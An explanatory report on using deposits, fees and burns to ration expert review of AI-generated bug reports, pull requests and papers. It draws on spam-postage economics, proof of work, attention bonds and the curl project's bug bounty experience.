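# Bonds and stakes as a way to ration human review of AI-generated contributions

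## Cheap contributions, scarce reviewers and what a stake is

Many institutions depend on work sent in by strangers. Open-source software projects take bug reports and code changes from anyone with an account, and journals take manuscripts. An expert has to check each item before others can rely on it. A stake is something of value, usually money, that a person puts at risk when submitting work or disputing someone else's. People who lose something when their work turns out to be bad have a reason to submit less bad work, which leaves experts more time for the rest. Economists worked out versions of this idea for email spam in the 2000s. It now matters for code, bug reports and papers because AI has made them very easy to produce but only somewhat easier for a human expert to check.

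### Why checking costs more than producing

An AI tool can generate a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, in seconds. The effort of reviewing one has not dropped to match, as the code-hosting company GitHub pointed out in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. A bug report, for example, only has to describe a way in which the program might fail. The reviewer has to follow that path through the real code, often by trying to reproduce the failure, and cannot stop until the failure occurs or something in the code rules it out. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, finding out whether a report is real means doing most of the work of validating it by hand. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each security report occupied three or four people for half an hour to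 three hours each. That comes to between one and a half and twelve hours of expert time per report.

Some bad work is quick to dismiss. The O'Reilly essay describes an entire research paper produced by an AI coding tool, including experiments the tool had really run. Its author guessed that a specialist would need two or three minutes to see that the paper was poor, and much longer to explain why. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers (the people who run open-source projects) typically closed the pull requests they had flagged as AI "slop" within three days, and mostly gave no reason. Reviewers need to spend more time when a wrong rejection would do harm. A maintainer can close a dull code change on a hunch, but a security team that dismisses a bug report on a hunch may leave a real vulnerability unfixed.

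The person who causes this work does not have to do it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares reviewers' time to a shared pasture, because each contributor gains by sending one more item and somebody else has to check it. Economists call such a burden on others an externality. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests were low quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. They made these estimates from memory, and the figures combine bad work with work that merely came from an AI.

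Before AI, the labour of producing a contribution helped filter submissions. If a patch took a weekend to write, a maintainer could infer that its author cared about the project and probably understood it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, argue that reviewers may no longer be able to infer effort or understanding from the code itself. The 239 practitioners they surveyed did not reject AI-written changes as such, but wanted a narrow scope, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the change after it was merged. A stake is another way to restore a burden on contributors that AI has removed. It can also fall mostly on people who submit bad patches, whereas the labour of writing a patch weighed just as heavily on people who submitted good ones.

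### A running example

Suppose a project receives 100 AI-written contributions a week, its reviewers can handle 20, and each review costs the project $50. It spends $1,000 a week on review and would need $5,000 to review everything. The $50 is a round number, and it is low for security reports, which at curl's rate take at least ninety minutes of expert time each. Better tools narrow the gap but don't close it. People who use AI told the Linux Foundation that it cut their review time by more than 40%, and a 40% cut would let this project review 33 contributions a week instead of 20.

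How much a stake can help depends on the confirmed rate, the share of submitted reports that reviewers find to be real. If 10 of the 100 are good and the reviewers pick 20 at random, they find two good ones on average, at a cost of $500 each, and leave the other eight unread. A stake that deterred 80 bad contributions would let the reviewers read all that remained and find all ten good ones, at $100 each. If 60 of the 100 are good, even a stake that deterred every bad contribution would leave 60 good ones when the reviewers can read only 20, and the project would still need a way to decide which matter most.

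Projects of both kinds exist. The pull requests in Vanderose's study, which peaked in number in May 2026, were rarely merged. But curl has moved to the other kind. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring and that the harder problem was a high volume of accurate ones. A true contribution can also be worthless. Baltes and colleagues describe how different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security list until it became, in Linus Torvalds's words, "almost entirely unmanageable".

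The political scientist Ryan Briggs concludes from this, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, that making authors bear the cost of review is an appropriate response to a flood of low-quality papers, but a mistake if much of the cheap new research is good, as Briggs expects. This objection to stakes is sound against a flat charge that serves only as a spam filter. It is weaker where submitters choose how much to risk, because the size of the stake can then indicate which good contributions they think are most important.

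### Roles and kinds of stake

In this report, a contribution is anything that someone sends to a project, platform or journal for acceptance, such as a bug report, a code change, a paper or a factual claim. The submitter is the person, firm or AI agent that sends it, and the reviewer is the human expert whose time is scarce. Some designs add a challenger, who puts up a stake on the claim that a contribution is bad and thereby triggers a review that would not otherwise happen. If the parties disagree about the result, an adjudicator decides. The adjudicator can be an expert, a jury, a vote among the holders of a digital token, a computer program or an AI model. One person may hold two of these roles, but this can cause problems, as when a reviewer also hears appeals against their own decisions.

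"Bond" is another word for stake. A deposit is a stake that the submitter gets back if the contribution passes review and loses if it fails. A fee is a payment that the project keeps whether the contribution passes or fails. A burn is a fee that the system destroys so nobody profits from it. The table shows what each costs two submitters who put up $50, one with a 90% chance of passing and one with a 10% chance. It leaves out any reward for success.

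| | If the contribution passes | If it fails | Average cost at a 90% chance | Average cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Submitter gets $50 back | Submitter loses $50 | $5 | $45 |
| Fee | Project keeps $50 | Project keeps $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Burn | Nobody has the $50 | Nobody has the $50 | $50 | $50 |

Besides money, a stake can be points on a platform or the right to submit again next month, as long as the submitter values them and cannot easily get more.

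### Three jobs

The simplest purpose of a stake is to deter bad submissions. Sending 500 unchecked reports in the hope that one will earn a reward is a good plan when each attempt is free, but not when each failure costs $50. The stake can deter submitters who don't know which of their reports are bad, as long as they know that most of them are.

A stake can also reveal what the submitter privately knows. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes a scheme for email that relies on the sender knowing what is in a message before the recipient spends any time on it. If the recipient demands a deposit, senders sort themselves, because those who expect their message to be welcome risk little. Economists call this screening. In the table, the deposit costs the weak submitter nine times as much as the strong one. The fee costs both the same,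 so any sorting under a fee has to come from what they stand to gain by passing.

This may not carry over well to AI-written work. The writer of an advertisement knows that it is an advertisement, but someone who submits an AI's bug report may not know whether the bug exists. Stenberg thought in 2025 that many of the people sending false reports to curl sincerely believed they were helping. A submitter who is confident but wrong will post a deposit as readily as an expert, so a deposit is evidence of the submitter's confidence, which is only as reliable as their checking. Still, a deposit gives the submitter a reason to check before sending, and AI has made checking easier too. By October 2026 Stenberg was finding that AI-written reports often came with a working demonstration of the bug, which had once been difficult for reporters to produce and now took "a prompt or two".

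The remaining purpose of a stake is to pay for review, and the kinds of stake differ in how much they raise. Suppose the 20 weekly reviews cost $1,000 in total and each contribution carries a $50 stake. If the stake is a deposit that deters most bad work, so that 18 of the 20 contributions pass, the project collects $100 from the two that fail. If the deposit deters nobody and 18 fail, the project collects $900. A deposit therefore raises more money when it deters less bad work. A burn raises nothing, while a fee raises the full $1,000 in both cases, although $900 of that comes from good contributors in the first case.

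A reviewer who keeps the stake of every contribution that fails has a reason to fail good ones. A project can remove that incentive by destroying forfeited deposits, which still deters bad contributions. In the model of Loder and colleagues, however, everyone does at least as well when the recipient gets the payment as when it is destroyed. They also found a milder form of the incentive problem, because a recipient who keeps the money can set the price higher than is best for senders and recipients together.

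### Other ways to ration

Any project that receives more contributions than it can review is already rationing reviews, even if it has no rule for doing so. The default is a queue. In the running example, 80 contributions a week go unread, so after ten weeks the backlog is 800 and the newest arrival faces a wait of 40 weeks. Waiting burdens contributors but compensates nobody. It hardly affects an AI agent with hundreds of other reports in circulation, and is hardest on a person with an urgent and genuine bug. Queues work better when the project already knows what can wait. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of December 5, 2026 that the curl team had put off a batch of 25 low-severity findings until after a release.

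Reputation systems filter submitters by their track record. They add no burden for honest regular contributors, but they fail where accounts are free, because a submitter with a ruined record can open a new one. (Many accounts under one party's control are called false identities, or Sybils.) Projects can respond by requiring an introduction. GitHub describes Vouch, an experimental system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto in which trusted maintainers must vouch for people before they can take part. This makes it harder for newcomers to contribute. Rahman and colleagues cite one study in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but under 2% of the commits, and another in which the merge rate of one-time contributors fell about 18% below what the study's model predicted without AI-generated contributions. A stake doesn't depend on the submitter's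 history, so a stranger with $50 and a real bug to report gets the same hearing as a regular contributor, but it excludes people who can't afford the $50.

Automated filters, unlike queues and reputation scores, judge the contribution itself. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already used AI tools to help vet contributions. Filtering before submission can greatly reduce volume. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. But a filter may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the contribution, as the O'Reilly essay argues. In May 2026 an AI scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after some hours of work the security team was left with one, according to Stenberg's post *Mythos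 finds a curl vulnerability*. Models have improved since then. Still, a filter can use only the text and the code, while a stake draws on what else the submitter knows, so a project can gain from using both.

A price can be set without judging quality. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on the load that enters review in each period and incentives that make long and numerous submissions cost more than short ones, regardless of content. This protects reviewers' hours but does not by itself ensure that those hours go to the good contributions.

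### Where the idea comes from

Spam is the closest precedent. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought spammers and their merchants about $200 million worldwide. Spammers could ignore the cost to others because they paid almost none of it, and most proposals for email postage and deposits try to make them pay some.

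Bug bounties are rewards that companies and projects pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, once reviewers confirm them. People who submit reports usually lose nothing if they are rejected. This worked while even a plausible report took skill to write. Baltes and colleagues point out that bounties now reward sending as many AI-generated reports as possible, and curl closed its bounty programme in January 2026.

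Because computation on a blockchain is expensive, cryptocurrency systems called optimistic rollups process transactions elsewhere. They then post the results to the blockchain along with the transaction data, so anyone can redo the computation and check it. The operator puts up a bond, and the blockchain accepts the results unless a challenger disputes them within a fixed period, often about a week. The expensive check therefore happens only when somebody is willing to bet that it will find an error.

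Peer prediction is a way to pay reviewers when nobody can look up the right answer. Each reviewer's payment depends on how their report compares with those of others who examined the same item. Economists choose the payment formula so that an honest report earns the most on average, as long as the other reviewers are honest too.

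## Charging the submitter: deposits, fees and email postage

A stake deters a submission when the submitter expects to lose more by sending it than by holding it back. This depends on four numbers. R is the reward if the contribution passes review, S is the deposit that the submitter loses if it fails, c is the cost of producing it, and p is the submitter's own estimate of its chance of passing. On average the submitter wins pR, forfeits (1 − p)S and spends c, so producing and sending the contribution pays if

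pR − (1 − p)S − c ≥ 0.

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of passing at which a contribution is worth sending:

p ≥ (S + c) / (R + S).

If a bug bounty pays $1,000 and an AI-written report costs $1 to produce, the threshold for sending a report without a deposit is a 1/1,000, or 0.1%, chance of being right. A report with a 1% chance earns its sender $9 on average, so it makes sense to send hundreds of them. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the programmer Bram Cohen describes receiving such reports. Cohen argues that long shots used to be rare because thinking up a possible attack took more work than checking it. Cohen proposes a deposit of around $100, which raises the threshold to 101/1,100, or about 9.2%. The sender of the 1% report then loses $90 on average.

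The formula also shows the effect of AI reducing c. If the same report had taken $200 worth of somebody's time, the threshold would have been 20% with no deposit. With c at $1, the project needs a deposit of about $249 to restore that threshold. Somebody who is 90% sure of a report used to spend $200 on it whether or not it was right, and now spends $1 and forfeits about $25 of the deposit on average.

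Suppose that, without a deposit, the project in the running example receives 100 contributions a week. Ten have a 90% chance of reporting a real bug, and 90 have a 1% chance. Reviewers who read 20 at random find about two real bugs. With a $100 deposit, only the ten strong contributions arrive, and reviewers read them all for $500 and find about nine real bugs. The project misses the average of 0.9 real bugs among the other 90, but finding them would have taken $4,500 of review.

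Deterring reports with less than a 50% chance of being real takes a deposit of $998, and raising that threshold to 90% takes $8,990. Thresholds this high are rarely desirable. If a real bug is worth $1,000 to the project, and a report costs $1 to produce and $50 to review, then the report is worth producing and reviewing whenever its chance of being real is above 51/1,000, or 5.1%. A deposit of about $53 gives submitters that threshold. Loder and colleagues reach a similar answer for email, where the charge that is best for everyone together equals the recipient's expected net loss from reading a message. A project with fully booked reviewers should charge more than this, because each review displaces another that might have found a bug.

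### Deposits compared with fees and burns

With a fee F, sending is worthwhile if pR − F − c ≥ 0, so the minimum p is (F + c)/R. For a $100 fee and a $1,000 reward, this threshold is 10.1%, close to the 9.2% threshold for the deposit. A burn gives the same threshold as a fee.

| Reward | Charge | Lowest chance worth sending | Average charge to a submitter who is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | 0.1% | $0 |
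| $1,000 | $100 deposit | 9.2% | $10 |
| $1,000 | $100 fee or burn | 10.1% | $100 |
| $50 | $100 deposit | 67.3% | $10 |
| $50 | $100 fee or burn | Never worth sending | None, because nobody sends |

The thresholds are close because a submitter with a 10% chance will usually lose the deposit anyway. A deposit costs people who are usually right less than a fee does, and this difference matters most where rewards are small. If the charge is larger than the reward, a fee stops everyone who submits for the reward, but a deposit still lets confident submitters through.

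Fees are simpler than deposits because nobody has to argue about a refund. That may be one reason 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals charge for submission, by the count in *The Price of Submission* (2026). Cohen would prefer a deposit with generous refunds, so that people who made an earnest mistake get their money back, and would turn to a fee only if refunds led to too many disputes.

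Generous refunds weaken the deterrent. If reviewers refund nine in ten of the reports that fail, the average loss on a failed report falls from $100 to $10, and the threshold drops from 9.2% to about 1.1%. A report with a 1% chance of success then only just loses money on average. A sender's expected charge in Loder and colleagues' email scheme likewise equals the bond multiplied by the chance that the recipient keeps it. Refunding honest mistakes depends on reviewers being able to recognise them, and an AI can write an earnest-sounding report about a bug that doesn't exist.

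### When reviewers are wrong

So far p has been the chance that a contribution passes review, which is not quite the chance that it is good. Let a be the rate at which reviewers wrongly reject valid work. Even a submitter who is certain that a bug is real passes with probability only 1 − a, and will not submit if 1 − a is below the threshold.

With a $1,000 reward and a $100 deposit this hardly matters, because reviewers would have to reject about 91% of valid reports before a submitter who was certain their report was valid gave up. With a $50 reward and the same deposit, the threshold is 101/150, or about 67%, so the same submitter gives up once reviewers wrongly reject more than about a third. A flat deposit across a bounty programme can therefore be too weak for the largest rewards and prohibitive for the smallest. A project can avoid this by setting the deposit as a share of the reward.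 At 10%, the $50 report requires a $5 deposit and the threshold falls to about 11%.

Error rates of this order are plausible for some kinds of review. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) cites a study of several conferences and journals in which referees made conflicting recommendations on about a third of manuscripts. If two referees err independently, and equally often on good and bad papers, that much disagreement implies that each is wrong about 21% of the time. If reviewers erred that often, submitters facing a $100 deposit and a $50 reward would need to be about 80% sure that their work was good before sending it.

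Mistakes in the other direction can be worse for the project because they weaken the deposit as a deterrent. The same reviewers would pass 21% of worthless submissions, well above the 9.2% threshold for a $1,000 reward. With a $100 deposit, someone who knowingly sent a worthless report would still gain about $131 on average. The project would have to ask for a deposit of about $267 to make this unprofitable.

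Reviewers of bug reports should make fewer mistakes than referees, since they can often run the program and watch it fail, but they still make some. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) recounts a case reported by the security company GitGuardian, whose reports of leaked private keys earned nothing because the screeners demanded proof that would have required an actual attack. The paper treats wrongful rejection as a random cost of taking part, and a deposit makes that cost larger.

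### Good submitters who stay away

The threshold formula assumes that submitters care only about their average gain. If a report has a 20% chance of earning $1,000 and the deposit is $100, sending it gains $119 on average, but the submitter loses $101 four times out of five. A student with one such report may well decide not to send it. A firm with 500 can expect to gain about $59,500 and is almost certain to come out ahead. So when reports are above the threshold, stakes are least likely to deter high-volume senders, the group they are meant to restrain.

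Other people can't afford the deposit at all. John Levine, who writes the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, pointed out in *Attention Bonds* (2008) that a two-dollar bond could be a large part of a week's spending money for somebody at a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who probably had no bank account to pay it from. Slow review makes this worse, because a hunter with 20 reports waiting has $2,000 tied up until the reviewers reach them.

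Oyama and colleagues model what a project loses when good submitters leave. In the model, bounty hunters race attackers to find severe bugs in a company's software. Any entry cost, whether a deposit or the hours spent on a proof, falls only on the hunters, because attackers never submit anything. In the main numerical example, a higher entry cost reduces the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. The company then spends less on review and rewards but suffers more successful attacks, and it gains overall only if its review burden was already heavy. If the company can adjust its reward freely, a higher entry cost never helps it in this example, because it could have reduced the number of hunters by lowering the reward.

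The model understates the value of deposits against AI-written junk. It includes no low-quality reports, as the paper acknowledges, so it leaves out the main benefit of a deposit. But the harm it describes is real and would be easy to miss. When a deposit drives some hunters away, each remaining hunter succeeds more often, so a platform that tracks success per hunter will see an improvement even though the hunters together find fewer bugs.

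Oyama and colleagues also give a test that companies can apply to their own records. An entry cost has certainly helped if the money saved on review and rewards exceeds the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the damage from one missed severe bug. Suppose a company would otherwise review all 100 weekly contributions in the running example. The $100 deposit then saves $4,500 in review and $900 in rewards each week, and loses 0.9 of a valid report. If all of these bugs are severe, the deposit has certainly paid off as long as a missed bug does less than $6,000 of damage, as would be true for many projects. A bank could lose far more than that from one bug. In that case the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never find the bugs that the deposit kept from being reported.

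### Who gets the forfeited money

Deposits add more to a project's incentive to reject good work when the project pays a small reward or none. A project that wrongly rejects a valid $1,000 bug report and keeps the $100 deposit gains $1,100, but $1,000 of that is the reward it avoids paying, and bug bounties had that problem before anyone proposed deposits. If the reward is only $50, the deposit makes up two thirds of the gain. If the reward is having a paper published or a patch merged, for which the project pays nothing, the deposit is the entire gain.

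Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a recipient might return a bond even when free to keep it. Someone known for returning bonds attracts senders who would otherwise find writing too risky, and senders with limited time will favour recipients who charge less. The same pressures apply to a well-known bounty programme, because good hunters can take their reports elsewhere. But these pressures don't restrain swindlers, who, Cohen warns, could set up bounties for fake projects full of security holes, pocket the deposits and refuse to pay any reward.

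Burning the forfeits removes the profit from this fraud, and so does giving them to charity, which a reader suggested in reply to Cohen. *SPAM* (2011), a survey of ways to control junk mail, describes an earlier email scheme in which senders posted a bond and lost part of it to an independent non-profit for each spam complaint. Loder and colleagues also consider sending forfeits to a charity or the government, so that recipients would have no reason to falsely call a message spam. In either case the money no longer pays for review, and a project that rejects a valid report still avoids paying the reward. A fee also removes the temptation to reject a valid report for its stake, because the project keeps the same amount whatever it decides.

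### Paying for email with computing time

Researchers first worked through many of these problems for email. Dwork and Naor (1992) begin *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* with one of them returning from a short holiday to 241 messages. They did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp, so they proposed that senders spend computing time instead of money.

In their scheme, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before the recipient's computer will accept the message. The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check. In their example, solving it takes 10 seconds and checking it a hundredth of a second. One suggested puzzle is finding a square root in arithmetic modulo a large prime number. For a prime of 1,024 binary digits, the known methods need around a thousand multiplications, while the recipient can check the answer with one.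 Solving many puzzles together must also take about as much work per puzzle as solving one, so that bulk senders gain no advantage. Each puzzle depends on the message, the time and the destination, so a sender can't reuse an old solution.

If the sender's computer must spend 10 seconds solving a puzzle for each message, it can send at most 8,640 messages a day. Dwork and Naor made exceptions for mail that people wanted. Recipients could keep a list of regular correspondents who didn't have to solve puzzles. Organisations with legitimate bulk mail could pay a trusted agent who held a secret shortcut to the solutions, and the fee could go to the recipients.

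Adam Back independently devised a similar scheme, Hashcash, and announced working software for it on a cryptography mailing list in *hash cash postage implementation* (Back, 1997). Hashcash uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of binary digits that looks random. In the later, simplified version, the sender hashes the recipient's address and the date together with one trial number after another until the result begins with a required number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected number of attempts. The successful combination serves as a stamp, which the recipient checks with a single hash. The recipient also keeps a list of used stamps to detect reuse.

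Back estimated that a 17-bit stamp took about nine seconds to make on the computer used for the announcement. Back thought that a million 20-bit stamps would take more computing than spammers had, and that charging one cent of electronic cash per message instead would cost them $10,000 per million messages, more than they were likely to earn. Back also suggested a true deposit, in which users of an anonymous mail server would put up $25 or a large computation, and lose both the stake and the account if they broke the rules.

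Solving a puzzle is a burn, because the computing time is gone whether or not the recipient likes the message. The puzzle therefore raises c and leaves S at zero. Since it puts the same burden on wanted and unwanted messages, it can stop spam without stopping ordinary mail only if spammers send far more messages per computer than other people do.

### The calculation that sank proof of work

Such puzzles are called proof of work. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard they would need to be. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, and then calculated in two ways what daily limit would stop spammers.

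The first calculation assumes that spammers buy their own computers. Laurie and Clayton put the running cost at no more than $1 per machine per day, and assumed that the spammer would want another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid as much as a tenth of a cent per message, and might do so again if spam became scarce. At that price a spammer must send 2,000 messages a day from each machine to cover the $2, so the puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to keep a machine from sending more than that. A limit of 2,000 is 33 times what the average user sends. But spammers would buy faster machines than ordinary people have, and even the best puzzle designs left a fourfold difference in speed, which reduced the margin to about eight times.

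The second calculation assumes that spammers use other people's computers, which they had already begun to do by spreading viruses. A hijacked machine can solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing, and the spammer pays nothing for the electricity or the hardware. If spammers control a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail means limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Each puzzle must then take 346 seconds, which leaves a margin of only about four.

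Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Over a whole day, only 0.6% to 1.6% sent more email than the proof-of-work limits would allow. But many people turn on their computer only long enough to send their mail, while a hijacked machine can work around the clock. When Laurie and Clayton converted the daily limits to hourly ones, the looser limit hindered 5% of legitimate users and the stricter one 13%. They concluded that a puzzle on every message was not a viable answer to spam. According to CircleID, an internet policy site, Dwork came to agree that hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable for email.

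Several people replied that not every message needed a puzzle. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring one only for mail that a filter already suspected. Debin Liu and Jean Camp combined the puzzle with reputation, on the grounds that a computer that suddenly starts sending mail is at least 95% likely to be sending spam. Back objected that the calculation ignored designs that required a puzzle only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the numbers, but answered that such designs brought many complications. These replies might have made the puzzle workable, but they needed a good filter or a record of senders' behaviour, and anyone who had those could already block most spam without a puzzle.

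### The attention bond and the success of filters

Loder and colleagues proposed a deposit for email called the attention bond. Each recipient sets the amount strangers must deposit to send a message, and decides after reading it whether to keep the money or return it. Known correspondents don't need a bond. Unlike a computational puzzle, the bond costs welcome senders less than unwelcome ones.

Loder and colleagues argue that a bond can do better than even a perfect filter. Suppose a message would waste five cents of the recipient's time and bring the sender a dollar. A filter that protects the recipient would block it. If the sender instead posts a ten-cent bond and the recipient keeps it, the sender still gains ninety cents and the recipient gains five. This depends on the sender knowing roughly what the message is worth, and on the recipient not setting the bond too high.

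Evidence on how people respond to such charges is limited. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment by Robert Kraut and others in which charging for email made senders more selective and cut the number of messages, but recipients did not treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable. The experiment supports charging to reduce volume, but not the idea that reviewers could use a voluntary stake to judge which messages matter.

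Bonds faced strong practical objections. Levine expected fake banks to issue fake bonds, and swindlers to trick people into writing to them and then keep the money. Email also had no reliable way to identify senders. Levine estimated that even if only one message in a hundred carried a bond, the system would have to handle about a thousand times as many payments as PayPal, which then processed 500,000 a day. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, argued that hijacked machines could defeat bonds as well as puzzles, since software that controls a person's computer may be able to spend that person's money.

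Ordinary postage would have avoided disputes about refunds, but honest senders would have paid nearly all of it. The total would have been $91 billion a year at one cent per message, according to Laurie and Clayton's 2004 slides. In 2006, Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk mailers for direct access to inboxes. Marshall Van Alstyne, one of the inventors of the attention bond, told BU Today (*How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks*) that the charge would probably reduce fraudulent mail but increase unsolicited advertising. A legitimate advertiser can afford the fee, which is the same whether or not anyone wants the advertisement.

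Meanwhile, spam filters were getting better. The best commercial ones had already cut spam to about 6% of the volume of legitimate mail by the time Laurie and Clayton wrote. Email then moved to a few large providers such as Gmail and Yahoo, which could train filters on huge numbers of messages and track senders' reputations. According to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto, this removed the need for Hashcash. A filter also helps its first user, while postage is of little use until most senders adopt it.

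### What changes when the sender is an AI agent

Filters may work less well against AI-written contributions than against spam. A spam campaign consists of millions of similar messages, so a provider that sees many of them can recognise the rest. A bug report makes a claim about a particular program, and a filter has to check whether that claim is true.

Proof of work looks even weaker than it did for email. Websites have recently revived it with Anubis, a program that tries to keep out AI companies' crawlers by making each visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle. In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated in August 2025 that a small cloud computer of the kind Google provides free could solve the puzzles for 11,508 sites in about six minutes. Ormandy reached that number of sites by assuming one for each of the project's GitHub stars. Each solution gave access to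 one site for a week. Meanwhile, people with slow devices were complaining about the delay.

Harder puzzles wouldn't close the gap. *ClawXiv* (2026), a design for an archive of research by people and AI systems, requires newcomers to spend about one hour of processor time per submission if no existing author will vouch for them. It describes this as prohibitive for bulk spam, which seems doubtful. If an hour of processor time costs five cents, a thousand submissions cost $50, the price of a single review in the running example. An agent that spends a dollar on the AI model to write a report for a $1,000 bounty breaks even at a 0.1% chance of success, and the puzzle would raise that to 0.105%, too small a change to deter it. A puzzle would have to take a thousand hours to cost $50, and good contributors would pay that in full, whereas a $50 deposit costs a contributor who is 90% sure of getting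 it back only $5 on average.

Some designers would make clients prove that they are running an AI model, which costs more than computing hashes. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes, however, that a client can use a model to pass the test once and then switch to a simple script, which spreads the cost over everything the script does. A one-dollar test spread over a thousand submissions adds a tenth of a cent to each. Dwork and Naor's rule against bulk discounts applies here too, so a project that wants to deter mass submission has to charge for each contribution separately.

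Money is a more practical stake for contributions than it was for email. A project that receives 100 contributions a week has to handle only 100 payments, whereas Levine's objection about volume concerned hundreds of millions a day. Agents may also come to make small payments routinely. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) predicts that they will need micropayments, and describes payment channels that let two parties exchange money while using the underlying payment system only occasionally. Theft is still a problem, since an agent running on a stolen account risks somebody else's money. But a thief who sends 500 reports with a $100 deposit on each needs $50,000, and the account's owner is much more likely to notice that than some missing processor time.

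Contributions are harder to charge for than email in one respect. Someone who receives spam can usually recognise it at a glance and keep the bond, but a project can't fairly keep the deposit on a bug report until a $50 review has shown that the bug isn't real. A deposit therefore saves reviewers' time only by deterring submissions. A bad report that is submitted anyway takes just as long to review, although a forfeited deposit of $50 or more would cover the cost.

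Dwork and Naor ended their paper by hoping for a puzzle whose solution would serve some further purpose. A program that reproduces the failure is a good candidate for bug reports. It takes some computing to produce, and a reviewer can often check it by running it. AI has made these programs so easy to write that requiring one no longer deters many people, as Stenberg found at curl. They are still useful because they shorten each review, whereas a Hashcash stamp contains no information about the bug.

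## Bug bounties under a flood of AI-written reports

The curl project has documented in detail how AI affected its bug reports. Stenberg posts the figures, and the team publishes every report after handling it, including the incorrect ones. Stenberg estimates that curl has around thirty billion installations, and a small security team assesses every vulnerability report. Until January 2026, the project paid for confirmed vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs.

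### How curl's reports changed

In 2024, about 15% of the reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to Stenberg's estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). In his weekly letter of December 27, 2025, Stenberg mentioned nine new reports in a week, one of which the team had confirmed. Some of the reports took a long time to disprove. Nearly all the senders had used AI, which made the reports much longer than necessary, and one was 736 lines long.

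In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg accepted that charging reporters a refundable fee would probably slow the bad reports down, but he thought it a hostile step for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting such a fee, and he did not want the trouble of managing money. The project stopped paying rewards instead, though Stenberg had acknowledged months earlier, as Oyama and colleagues note, that even a smaller reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

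Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes a notice in which the project said bounties gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. In the submission threshold, this change lowered the reward R and left the stake S at zero.

The curl project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but soon regretted it because GitHub lacked, among other things, a way to publish rejected reports or label slop. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards. By then far fewer reports were coming in, but he could not tell whether this was because of the end of rewards or the move to GitHub.

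Reports soon picked up again, and they were better. On April 22, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them. Almost all showed signs of AI use.

For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, it was now receiving 200. Fewer than five of the 100 described a real vulnerability, compared with about 31 of the 200. The number that did not describe one therefore also rose, from at least 95 to about 169, but many of these described an ordinary bug worth fixing. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, put such reports at about 43% of the total for the earlier part of 2026. At that rate, about 86 of the 200 described an ordinary bug, and about 83 described neither a bug nor a vulnerability.

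### Why the recovery is hard to explain

Comparing the confirmed rates before and after January can't show whether ending the rewards worked, because curl dropped its rewards and changed its reporting channel twice in about a month, while AI models were improving. When asked what had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Other projects' experience supports him. Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other maintainers saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django, git and the Linux kernel, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had not seen the trend had little reason to answer, but ending curl's bounty cannot have improved the reports sent to Firefox.

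Ending the rewards may have helped a little. On March 20, almost three weeks after the return to HackerOne, Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter that obvious slop was still rarer than before the bounty ended. People who had sent slop could report through HackerOne again by then, so the lack of money may have kept some of them away. Better tools could also have led some of them to send good reports instead, and curl's figures don't separate the two effects.

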